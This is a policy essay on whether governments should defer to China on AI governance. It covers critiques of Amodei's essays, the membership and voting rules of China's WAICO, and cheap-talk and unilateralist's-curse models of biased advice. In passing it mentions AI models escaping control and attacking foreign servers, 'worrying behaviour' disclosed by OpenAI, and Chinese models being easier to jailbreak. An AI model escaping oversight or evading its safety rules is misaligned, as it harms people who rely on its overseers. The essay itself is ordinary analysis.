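This is a fair demand, and Amodei's passage does not meet it. Bauschard's other main criticism is less fair. He accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI will obey the state. But Amodei covers both the possibility that the Chinese projects lose control of their AI and the possibility that they keep control and use it.

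Shultz disputes Amodei's suggestion that Chinese labs would be more reckless than American ones. Amodei implies that Chinese developers do not care about misalignment but offers no evidence, and American companies have not been very careful to prevent it themselves. Within days of his essay, OpenAI disclosed six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models, and Amodei himself writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

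Shultz also wants to hold America to the same standard on military power. China may well misuse AI, and already uses it for censorship and predictive policing. But Shultz considers America the only country currently relying on AI for military dominance, and mentions its war with Iran. Shultz adds that in June Amodei said he did not know whether Claude, Anthropic's model, had played a role in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an Effective Altruism Forum reply to Amodei's January essay, argues that a country's authoritarianism concerns how it treats its own people and does not make it a threat to others.

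These are good reasons not to assume that an American lead would be safe, but they do little to support deferring to Beijing. If a government's conduct at home is poor evidence of its conduct abroad, then a country's elections do not make it harmless. But that does not show that China would be harmless with much more power than it has now.

Amodei's own company could benefit from his advice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar, observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. This fits Transformer's account of how the race story has served American companies. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check Amodei's premises, particularly on chips and distillation, where his proposals would hurt his competitors. But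 it does not show that the premises are false, and he has also offered to let outsiders watch his company work, which is hard to explain if the whole essay is marketing.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, criticises Amodei on different grounds. In a second essay in November, Amodei had repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also wants America not to lose to China. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless. Someone who fears Chinese dominance as much as Amodei does could therefore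 want a deal with Beijing more urgently than he does.

### A future run by the party

Amodei says little about what Chinese dominance would be like. In October 2025, OscarD, a non-American user of the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to work this out in the essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, partly to check whether having American friends was the only reason for supporting America. The essay is more favorable to Beijing than its conclusion suggests.

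OscarD begins with the usual complaints about China and discounts most of them. China persecutes minorities such as Tibetans and Uyghurs, but OscarD argues that in a future with trillions of people, this century's persecutions would be a small part of the total. Repression might even ease. Rulers police speech because they fear losing power, but a party with superintelligence could let people talk and use small drones to stop any revolt. Superintelligence might also make central planning work well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrialisation campaign. OscarD admits that secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed, but still expects people to live fairly well on average.

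The main loss would be in moral progress. OscarD thinks the best futures would look very different from today, and that people are more likely to find them where they can argue freely and take up odd ideas. Concern for animals, or for digital minds if those turn out to matter, would have less chance to spread. A pleasant future that never improved could miss most of the possible value. OscarD blames the weaker prospects for moral progress on China's system of government, not its culture, since Taiwan shares the culture and does much better.

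OscarD also considers what would happen before anyone wins. America is ahead, so any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would race without taking time for safety. A large American lead would at least allow a pause, though OscarD is not sure that America would use it. One point in favor of a Chinese lead is that Beijing might merge its labs, which would end the racing among them, but OscarD expects this effect to be weak. OscarD considers the chance of war too uncertain to forecast, and concludes that an American lead is better and that governments should keep compute from China.

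Readers who value democracy or human rights for their own sake will find this too kind to Beijing, as OscarD acknowledges. A serious objection from the other side is that the argument about moral progress compares a Chinese dictatorship with an America that stays liberal. One commenter doubted that Western government would survive advanced AI at all. If a few companies or officials could use superintelligence to entrench themselves in Washington, most of the difference OscarD cares about would disappear. The commenter thought both futures very risky and was torn between them, but leaned slightly, if at all, towards the Chinese one, despite a family history with the party.

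The comments also show how hard it is to compare the two countries' values. That commenter suggested that belief in eternal punishment, which might be terrible to build into a powerful AI, was more common in the West. Researchers who had surveyed over 1,000 people across several countries replied that about 16–19% of their Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans, but warned that online surveys are unreliable on such questions. In any case, the party rather than Chinese citizens would decide what a Chinese superintelligence did.

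OscarD's argument about safety bears most directly on deference. A country that let China take the lead because it trusted Beijing's caution would create the narrow lead and hurried competition that OscarD expects to be most dangerous. It could avoid this only if Chinese labs were also restrained.

### Beijing's interest in catching up

The Strategist's article calls China's proposals largely self-serving. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who says China wants access to foreign models, talent, chips and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". The article interprets Xi's objection in July to "overstretching" national security in AI as a criticism of American restrictions. It considers the objection hypocritical because China's government has itself turned trade, data and rare earths into security matters.

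Self-interest is more of a problem because it often pushes Beijing towards different policies than caution would. Sharing open-weight models helps a country that is behind, but the models can't be recalled once they are released. Ending the chip controls would help Chinese labs train larger models, whether or not it made AI safer. A government that followed Beijing on these questions could weaken the controls on the most dangerous systems while believing that it was being careful.

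Chinese commentators describe the same interest as a matter of fairness. Xin Qiang of Fudan University argues that AI governance should not lock in existing technological advantages (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). A country in second place can reasonably want that. But some effective safety rules would lock in advantages, because a rule that stops everyone from training larger models keeps the current leader ahead.

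Still, the cynical reading does not explain everything. If Beijing cared only about weakening America, it would probably demand a cap on training just above the level of its own best models, so that American labs would have to stop while Chinese labs caught up. None of Beijing's main texts contains such a cap. Perhaps it wants to overtake America and does not want to be held back by a cap, or doubts that anyone would agree to one. Either way, its safety proposals are too vague to do America much harm, and its self-interest shows most clearly in its complaints about chip controls.

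American officials and companies have interests too. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called this groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused America of seeking a monopoly. When Trump was asked that month about slowing AI down, he answered that "whoever wins AI, wins". Disqualifying every self-interested adviser would leave a third country with none, so it would do better to discount each side's advice where that side stands to gain. On this basis, Beijing's opinion of chip controls is worth very little, as is Anthropic's, while a Chinese warning about a Chinese model would be worth a good deal more.

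### No outside authority

The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI itself, not to Beijing's character. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected such governance at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026 and urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He used the term to mean the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs through partnerships among free-market economies, and contrasted it with governments trying to build every layer of the technology at home.

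Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). He also promised to keep racing for undisputed leadership (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He repeated the position in Shenzhen in November.

Accountability provides a better argument for national control of AI policy than the one Trump has given. If a minister in Paris approves a dangerous model, French voters can remove the government, but they cannot remove an official in Beijing and have little influence over a UN agency. An authority has less reason to correct its mistakes if none of the people affected can dismiss it. On this argument, a country should make its own decisions even if a foreign government has better judgement, much as a patient may refuse treatment that a doctor rightly recommends.

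A patient who refuses treatment mostly harms himself, but AI agents that escaped from a Californian lab could attack servers in Kenya, where nobody had a vote on the lab's precautions. So the argument from accountability supports giving other countries some say over American labs, which is the opposite of what Trump wants.

Many governments seem to accept this. On the day of Trump's speech, the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is"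 with even Xi's position.

Not all American labs sided with Trump either. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council the next day that "we could lose control of the future to AI". A government that joins an oversight body gives up some freedom, but it shares in the body's decisions instead of simply adopting Beijing's.

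The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes giving the power to certify the most dangerous AI systems, and restrict them if necessary, to a body with wider legitimacy than Amodei's group of democracies. Both Beijing and governments that distrust it would have a voice in that body.

### Where the objections conflict

People who hold one of these objections often have to reject another. Anyone who accepts Trump's objection would refuse to defer to Beijing even if it were right about every risk, and would refuse to defer to Brussels or the UN for the same reason. The objection therefore doesn't identify anything wrong with Beijing in particular. It is also hard to reconcile with American policy towards other countries. Amodei wants Washington to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of data centres outside China, which would in effect mean an American official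 telling a foreign operator which customers it could serve.

The last part of Amodei's plan requires international coordination, but Trump has rejected global controls. An American president who followed Amodei would negotiate limits with Beijing and have someone verify compliance. Even Amodei said, in a television interview after his essay, that America and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. Shultz, who is otherwise critical of him, complained only about the wording, because Amodei had said that "even the Chinese" do not want bioterrorism.

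The objections about values and power also apply to different kinds of deference. If Kenya copied Chinese rules on content moderation, it would import censorship without helping China dominate anyone. If Washington accepted a one-sided limit on training runs, measured only in FLOP, the limit would involve no censorship, but China could still pull ahead.

The Strategist's article combines the charges of self-interest and illiberal values. Both may be true, but they suggest different ways of dealing with Beijing. If Beijing mainly wants chips, Washington could offer some in exchange for inspections of Chinese labs. Chips would achieve little if Beijing mainly wants other countries to adopt its political standards, and governments would then have to refuse those standards one by one while cooperating on the rest.

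## The governments joining Beijing's AI organisation

Membership of WAICO is the closest existing arrangement to deference. China proposed and hosts the organisation, and has so far run it almost alone. Member governments accept an agenda that Beijing largely sets, but they keep their own laws.

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and the plan changed a good deal over the next twelve months. That summer the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described an organisation in which companies would have votes and countries would join in tiers. Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the main articles of the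 agreement that governments eventually signed and mentions neither corporate votes nor tiers.

CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists three areas of work for WAICO. The priority is now to build up developing countries' AI capacity, whereas guidelines used to come first. WAICO will also match countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, and support the United Nations in building a fair system of governance.

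Safety is not one of the three, although the agreement includes addressing AI risks among WAICO's purposes. A government that joined because it trusted Beijing's judgement about dangerous models would not yet have any such judgement from WAICO to follow.

### Who has joined

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (Feng and Tang, 2026) names some of the signatories. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for the economy, and Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who also runs its AI ministry. South Africa's science minister signed, according to BRICS Africa Channel. Laos and Pakistan sent their foreign ministers, but several of the other signatories have the job of obtaining technology and investment.

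Eight more countries signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 signatories. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman gave the same number on 9 November, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The rapid growth of the first month seems to have stopped, unless Beijing no longer counts newcomers as founding members.

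The signatories include:

- **Former Soviet states:** Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, all of which RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) names, and later Georgia
- **The rest of Asia:** China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Pakistan, and later Brunei, Iran and Vietnam
- **Africa:** Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, and later Sudan, Tanzania and Togo
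- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil and Venezuela, and later Dominica
- **The Balkans:** Serbia

The United States and the European Union stayed out. An article on Ludovika, a Hungarian university's site, attributes the American absence to Washington's hostility to any AI regulation, and the European absence to the EU's own AI law, which takes a very different approach. Magliveras also expects that the EU will never be interested. The Ludovika article overstates the European absence by suggesting that the rest of Europe stayed out too, since Serbia and Georgia joined and both belong to the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation.

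China is the only country listed above with a lab near the frontier, so if WAICO agreed to limit frontier training, the limit would bind Chinese companies and almost nobody else. WAICO cannot slow down American labs, though in principle its members could use it to ask China to slow down its own labs.

Signing the agreement does not legally make a country a member, and the agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian government published its acceptance on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Unless a third country has ratified with little publicity, WAICO does not yet legally exist, even though Xi announced its creation in July and it has a secretariat in Shanghai. In November the Chinese spokesman was still referring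 to preparations to establish it.

### What members agree to

WAICO's two organs are a Secretariat and a Council of member states. The Council makes the decisions and must try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend.

Magliveras describes nothing that would give China a veto or more than one vote, so on paper, at least, joining the organisation is far from deferring to Beijing. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and a two-thirds majority of 18 could then pass a decision against China's wishes. With the original 29 signatories, the quorum would be 20 and the majority 14. (Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two-thirds.)

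In the early months, however, the organisation could have only three members. Two would make a quorum, and a single vote could carry a decision if the other member present abstained. Magliveras worries that this would defeat the purpose of an international organisation. These early votes matter because the Council has a lot to settle at the start, including its rules of procedure, its financial regulations and each member's dues. The powers of its chairperson are also still undefined. If Kenya waited a year to ratify, China, Russia and one other country could already have written the rules. Kenya could try to change them later, but it would need two-thirds of the votes.

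Members pay annual dues on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the poorest countries. Magliveras could not see why the drafters chose this model. WAICO can also earn revenue from projects. It may take money from governments, companies, individuals and other international organisations if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Beijing or a company such as Alibaba could therefore end up paying for most of what WAICO does. That would give China more influence than the voting rules do, because poorer members would hesitate to outvote the country funding their training courses.

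To leave WAICO, a member must give a year's notice and pay any outstanding dues. The organisation covers only civilian AI, so members take on no duties regarding autonomous weapons and cannot raise concerns there about Chinese military AI.

It is less clear whether WAICO could tell members what their laws should contain. One of its functions is to "align and coordinate" AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks it could eventually produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. Chinese state television, by contrast, described it as a platform for exchange that will not place "unnecessary" limits on any country's AI development or affect that country's work with third parties. That wording leaves some room for limits that someone decides are necessary.

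The television account is probably closer to the truth for now. Governments align and coordinate voluntarily, and Magliveras describes no inspectors, penalties or procedure for handling a member that ignores a standard. A two-thirds vote in Shanghai might embarrass Brazil, but it would be unlikely to change Brazilian law unless Brazil's legislators wanted it to.

### Trust or a bargain

The governments joining Beijing's AI organisation mostly ask for technology and training. If they were joining because they trusted Beijing's judgement, they would presumably ask for Chinese risk assessments, or offer to accept Chinese safety tests in place of their own.

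Kazakhstan is the clearest example. At the Shanghai conference its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed a "Digital Bridge" with China and a year of joint AI projects in 2027, according to Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026). He also wanted WAICO to set up an international network of AI schools and research centres. The network's aims included promoting ethical AI, but none of these proposals would let China make decisions for Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan had already passed its own AI law in November 2025, months before there was an agreement to sign. It is also bargaining with the United States. During a visit by Tokayev to Washington that same month, it agreed a deal with the American chipmaker Nvidia worth up to $2 billion.

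Serbia is even less free to defer to Beijing. It is a candidate to join the European Union, and new members must adopt EU law, including the AI Act. If Serbia joins, the EU will set most of its AI rules, whatever the Council in Shanghai recommends. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 nonetheless calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe, in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). He objects that a European state is lending early legitimacy to an organisation built to make Beijing's approach seem normal. That legitimacy benefits Beijing, but Serbia can provide it without believing that Beijing is right.

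Kenya is an example of how little membership may add. Josef Gregory Mahoney, a professor in Shanghai writing for Global Times, says that Kenyan farmers are using AI monitoring systems developed with Chinese teams to raise their yields. He counts this as a result of the kind of cooperation WAICO stands for, but WAICO was only a few days old when he wrote, so the project must have come from ordinary dealings between the two countries. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Slovak institute CEIAS, suspects that WAICO will mostly be a "container" for work that China already does with individual countries.

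The benefits Beijing has announced are also modest, and do not obviously depend on joining. Xi offered his 5,000 training places to developing countries in general, according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*. If WAICO's 38 signatories took all of them, each would get about 26 a year. That would be useful for a small civil service, but no government would hand over its AI policy in return. Members' willingness to join for such modest benefits suggests that they think they are giving up very little.

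Some members may care more about having a voice. They have little say in decisions made in California, and some may prefer a vote in Shanghai to none. Even a government that trusted neither China nor the United States might join, because it would rather help write Beijing's proposals than receive them finished.

The best counterargument is that a bargain can slowly turn into deference. Caster points out that institutions train officials, coordinate research and set technical standards, which gradually shapes what people accept as good practice. An official from Togo who learned to assess AI systems on a Chinese course might later write Togo's rules in the same terms, without any minister deciding to follow Beijing. Blablová expects WAICO to give China a dependable group of supporters for its positions at the UN. The 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's members.

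This is a plausible prediction, but the organisation has barely started. The prediction would gain support if members began to copy Chinese testing standards, or voted with China on AI questions against their own interests. Such votes would be the better evidence, because members may also agree with China for their own reasons. Kazakhstan, for example, might well oppose American chip controls even if WAICO did not exist.

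### What the public thinks

Public opinion gives governments little reason to go further. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 adults outside the United States. It asked how far they trusted China, the United States, the European Union and their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share expressing trust was 27% for China, 37% for the United States, 53% for the EU and 55% for the respondents' own country.

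If countries chose which outside power to follow on AI by popularity, they would follow the EU. But the survey sample leaned towards Europe and rich countries elsewhere. It included Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa but not most of WAICO's other members, so the median for its 25 countries is weak evidence of opinion in Laos or Ethiopia.

The question was also broad. Someone might trust the EU to protect their data and still think Beijing is more likely to stop a dangerous training run. Pew finished its interviews before Li Qiang proposed WAICO, so the survey did not measure opinions on joining it.

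### Kimi K3 and the pull of free models

Many countries find WAICO less attractive than the Chinese models that come with it. Just before the Shanghai conference opened, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In August Chatham House reported that it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. It was also much cheaper to run than the leading American models. Chatham House argues that Beijing's attempt to lead on governance would gain little support without models like this.

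Download counts can exaggerate how widely people use Alibaba's Qwen models. Chatham House reports nearly one billion downloads in total, about a third of the number ChinaTechNews reports for six months alone. The two sources cannot be counting the same thing, and one developer may download a model many times. A better sign of real use is that developers have made more than 300,000 modified versions of Qwen.

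A government can use a Chinese model without trusting Beijing's opinions about risk. A ministry can download Kimi K3, retrain it to discuss any topic the ministry chooses, and keep running it after a quarrel with China. In that respect, an open-weight model leaves a government freer than a subscription to an American service, which the company or Washington can cut off. Blablová similarly thinks China might look like the more predictable partner after Washington's rapid changes of policy, such as short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models.

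However, the model's size limits this freedom in practice. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, several times the memory of a typical AI chip. Togo could download it for free and still need someone else's data centre to run it. This helps explain why Kazakhstan would want American chips as well as Chinese partners.

The supply of free Chinese models could also end. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models at all. Beijing could not take back Kimi K3, but it could keep the next model within China, or perhaps share it only with friendly countries. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, also sees a commercial problem, because nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can copy, and Chinese labs compete so fiercely that their breakthroughs produce almost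 no visible profit. A country that built its public services around these models would depend on both Beijing and the labs' investors for new ones.

Blablová thinks that Chinese norms may spread more through these models than through any document. She also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. She adds that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing. Encouraging this would be a good test of the organisation, because it would mean asking Chinese companies to do something inconvenient.

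### Washington asks countries to choose

Beijing does not require members to give up their American partnerships, while Washington has come closer to demanding a choice. After 35 countries signed Washington's AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026, the State Department drafted a letter to them saying that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warning against "duplicative initiatives".

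The draft letter named neither China nor WAICO, but ChinaTechNews had little doubt about the target and described the letter as a way to protect Pax Silica, an American-led technology grouping. Seven countries, including Japan, South Korea and Israel, founded Pax Silica in December 2025, and 25 have now signed its declaration. Countries can currently belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO, which the letter was meant to discourage.

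The draft letter was undated, and the State Department had not sent it by 19 August. It may never have become official policy. WAICO's membership has not grown since then, but there is no evidence that the letter was the reason. China and Russia went ahead with ratification.

Li Yong, of a Chinese society that studies the World Trade Organization, accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market in two. Beijing gains by looking less exclusive than Washington. As long as China asks for nothing exclusive, a government can join WAICO without thinking much about whether China judges AI risk well. An American ultimatum would force it to consider that question, though it would probably give more weight to what it stood to lose. Kazakhstan, for example, would have to weigh Nvidia's chips against Chinese models and training, and neither has much to do with which government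 better understands AI's dangers.

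## When it is rational to defer to an adviser with its own interests

Joining WAICO commits a government to so little that it can put off deciding how far to trust Beijing's judgement. To decide, it would have to work out how to use advice from someone who knows more than it does but wants something different, a problem economists have studied for decades. Their models break down the claim that Beijing is "a better steward" of AI than Washington into conditions that evidence could support or undermine, but they can't show whether the claim is true.

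### Why an adviser's words become coarse

In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an adviser who knows something the listener doesn't sends a message, and the listener then acts. Sending the message does not itself affect the adviser's payoff. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects some incorrect statements in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

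Suppose the danger from a new AI system is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows this number. The listener wants restraint equal to the danger, from none at 0 to a complete halt at 1. The adviser wants restraint higher by a fixed amount b, its bias, which the listener knows. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the restraint it wanted and what it got, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

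If b is 0.05 and the danger is 0.30, the adviser wants restraint of 0.35. If the listener took every number at face value, the adviser would report 0.35. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the adviser would report 0.40 instead. As each adjusted to the other, the numbers would soon become meaningless. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention and tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious, without disclosing his general preference.

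Vague words work better than exact numbers. Suppose the adviser says only that the danger is low, medium or high, and "medium" covers everything from about 0.13 to 0.47. A listener who hears "medium" applies restraint of 0.30, the midpoint, and one who hears "high" applies 0.73. If the danger is 0.30, the adviser can get more restraint only by saying "high", but 0.73 is far more than even the adviser wants, so it truthfully says "medium".

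Each boundary must fall at the level of danger where the adviser has no preference between the words on either side. At a danger of 0.47, for example, the adviser wants restraint of 0.52, and "medium" and "high" would each lead to restraint about 0.22 away from that. This holds at every boundary only if each category is 4b (here 0.2) wider than the one below it. The three categories are therefore about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 wide. A fourth would not fit on a scale of length 1, because even if the lowest category had no width, the other three would add up to 1.2.

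"High" therefore covers more than half the scale, so the listener learns least when the danger is greatest. If b is 0.25 or more, not even two categories are possible, and the adviser's messages are uninformative. A worse outcome, called babbling, is also always possible, in which the listener ignores every message and so the adviser has no reason to send a meaningful one. The figures below assume that the two sides use as many categories as they can.

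### Listening, obeying and ignoring

A listener can hear the adviser and then decide for itself, promise in advance to apply whatever restraint the adviser names, or ignore the adviser and always apply a restraint of 0.5. With b at 0.05, the average squared error is about 0.016 for listening and then deciding, 0.0025 for obeying and 0.083 for ignoring.

Obeying the adviser works better here than listening and then deciding, even though a listener who keeps the decision can never be talked into something against its interests. An adviser who expects obedience has no reason to exaggerate, so it names exactly the level of restraint it wants, and the listener is always wrong by 0.05. If the listener keeps the decision, it hears only one of three vague messages, and loses more from their vagueness than it would from the adviser's bias.

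Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, made this comparison for a wide range of cases. He found that a decision-maker should hand the decision to a better-informed agent, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through the case described here, in which obeying beats listening whenever the adviser's words are informative at all. His formulas give these average squared errors:

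| Bias b | Listening | Obeying | Obeying up to a ceiling | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

The listener does worse by obeying the adviser than by ignoring it once b exceeds about 0.29, the point where b² equals 1/12. When b is 0.27, the listener still does better to obey than to ignore the adviser, even though it would be right to disbelieve everything the adviser says.

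The idea of a ceiling comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. The listener promises to follow the adviser's recommendation, but never to apply more restraint than 1 − b, where b is the adviser's bias. The ceiling makes little difference when the bias is small, but with it, obeying the adviser is better than ignoring the adviser until b reaches 0.5. For example, a government might promise to accept any delay that Beijing recommends, up to six months.

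The advantage of obeying depends on a credible promise to obey, which governments can rarely make. When the adviser recommends 0.35, the listener can work out that the danger is 0.30 and would rather apply 0.30. An adviser who expects this will exaggerate, which leads back to vague advice. A firm can commit itself by giving a manager a budget, but a parliament that had agreed to follow Beijing could repeal the law after the first unwelcome recommendation, and Beijing would know it. In practice, a government that tried to obey might do little better than one that only listened.

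Later papers add other reasons not to delegate the decision. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert also chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns only which action suits them, while one who has to persuade someone else may gather information useful to both. If every country obeyed Beijing, Chinese laboratories would have less reason to study a danger that mattered mainly to Brazil. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. For some levels of disagreement, this works better than letting the junior official decide.

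Public warnings are a further difficulty because trusting and sceptical governments hear the same words. Ottaviani shows that an adviser who can't tell them apart will exaggerate by b divided by the share of the audience that takes the advice literally. If b is 0.05 and half the audience is trusting, the adviser adds 0.10. The sceptical governments subtract 0.10 and learn the exact danger, while the trusting ones apply 0.10 too much restraint. The trusting governments' squared error is four times what it would be if everyone were trusting. So if Laos took Beijing's public advice literally and Brazil discounted it, Laos would do worse than if both had taken it literally.

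### When both sides make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the adviser knows the danger exactly and the listener knows nothing. Neither assumption holds for AI. Suppose instead that the adviser's estimate contains a random error whose average square is s², and that the listener has an independent estimate with an average squared error of v. If the listener obeys, its policy has an average squared error of b² + s², because it takes on both the adviser's bias and the adviser's mistakes. If it follows its own estimate, the average squared error is v, so obeying is better when b² + s² is less than v.

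If Beijing's estimates were typically off by 0.10 and Kenya's by 0.20, s² would be 0.01 and v would be 0.04. With a bias of 0.05, deferring would give Kenya an expected squared error of 0.0125, less than a third of what it would get by relying on itself. Deferring would remain the better choice until the bias reached about 0.17. But if Kenya hired evaluators as good as Beijing's, v would fall to 0.01, and any bias would make deferring the worse choice. The case for deferring therefore depends partly on how poor the listener's own estimates are, and a government can improve those.

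The rule leaves out a third option. If Kenya knew Beijing's bias, it could subtract that bias from Beijing's estimate and take a weighted average of the result and its own estimate, reducing the squared error to 0.008. This would work only if Beijing reported its estimate without anticipating the correction. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an adviser's messages can become less informative when the listener has private information. Averaging also helps less if the two estimates share mistakes, as they might if Kenya's evaluators had learned their methods on Chinese courses.

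A government that is unsure of the bias should also use the average of b², rather than the average of b, to decide whether to obey, because the loss from obeying depends on b². Suppose that b is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.50. The average of b² is then 0.126, about half as much again as the loss from ignoring the adviser, although the average bias of 0.275 is below the threshold of 0.29. Even a modest chance that Beijing is using its advice to win the race should therefore weigh heavily in the decision.

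### How large might Beijing's bias be?

Applying the model to Beijing is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the government's bias and restraint on AI can't be reduced to a single number. Still, the exercise suggests that whether it is rational to defer to Beijing depends on the question.

When a danger threatens everyone, the gap between the adviser's interests and those of the country deferring to it (b) may be small. If an open-weight model helped someone make a pathogen, the disease would reach China as well as Kenya, and both governments would probably want much the same precautions.

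Advice that a rival should stop is different, because the adviser gains from the delay itself. Suppose a training run were dangerous enough to justify a six-month delay at an American lab. Chinese labs would gain from those six months even if the run were safe, and they would gain more from a seventh or eighth month. Beijing would therefore prefer a longer delay than the danger justifies, because catching up is valuable to China, and b could easily be above 0.29. American advice that Chinese labs should stop has the same problem.

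The bias can also be negative, or towards permissiveness, as it may be in Beijing's advice on chip controls and open-weight models. In the model, a bias towards permissiveness does exactly as much harm as an equal bias towards caution. In reality it may do more, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Ottaviani also finds that listening to the adviser is better than obeying it if the listener can't tell which way the adviser is biased and both directions are equally likely.

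The bias in the Chinese government's advice also depends on which country receives it. A recommendation that was nearly unbiased for Kenya could be badly biased for the United States, because the United States has a lead over China to lose and Kenya does not.

The model's assumption that the bias is constant is probably wrong at the extremes. If a training run had a substantial chance of killing everyone, catching up would be worth nothing to Beijing, and its bias should shrink towards zero. The argument that the party's fear of losing power makes it careful relies on similar reasoning. But even then, Beijing's interests would match everyone else's only if it recognised the danger.

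### The unilateralist's curse

A government might give up some independence even if nobody were biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the most optimistic actor can cause harm even when everyone wants the common good, because each makes random mistakes about a project's value. In 1859, for instance, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few would do little harm, released some, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

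Even if no actor is reckless or selfish, one may still go ahead with a harmful project by mistake. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly approving the project, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five actors and a 10% chance each, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Other ways of deciding give very different results. Suppose that each of the five also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, and that their mistakes are independent:

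| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may proceed alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One actor decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Mutual veto | 0.001% | 41% |

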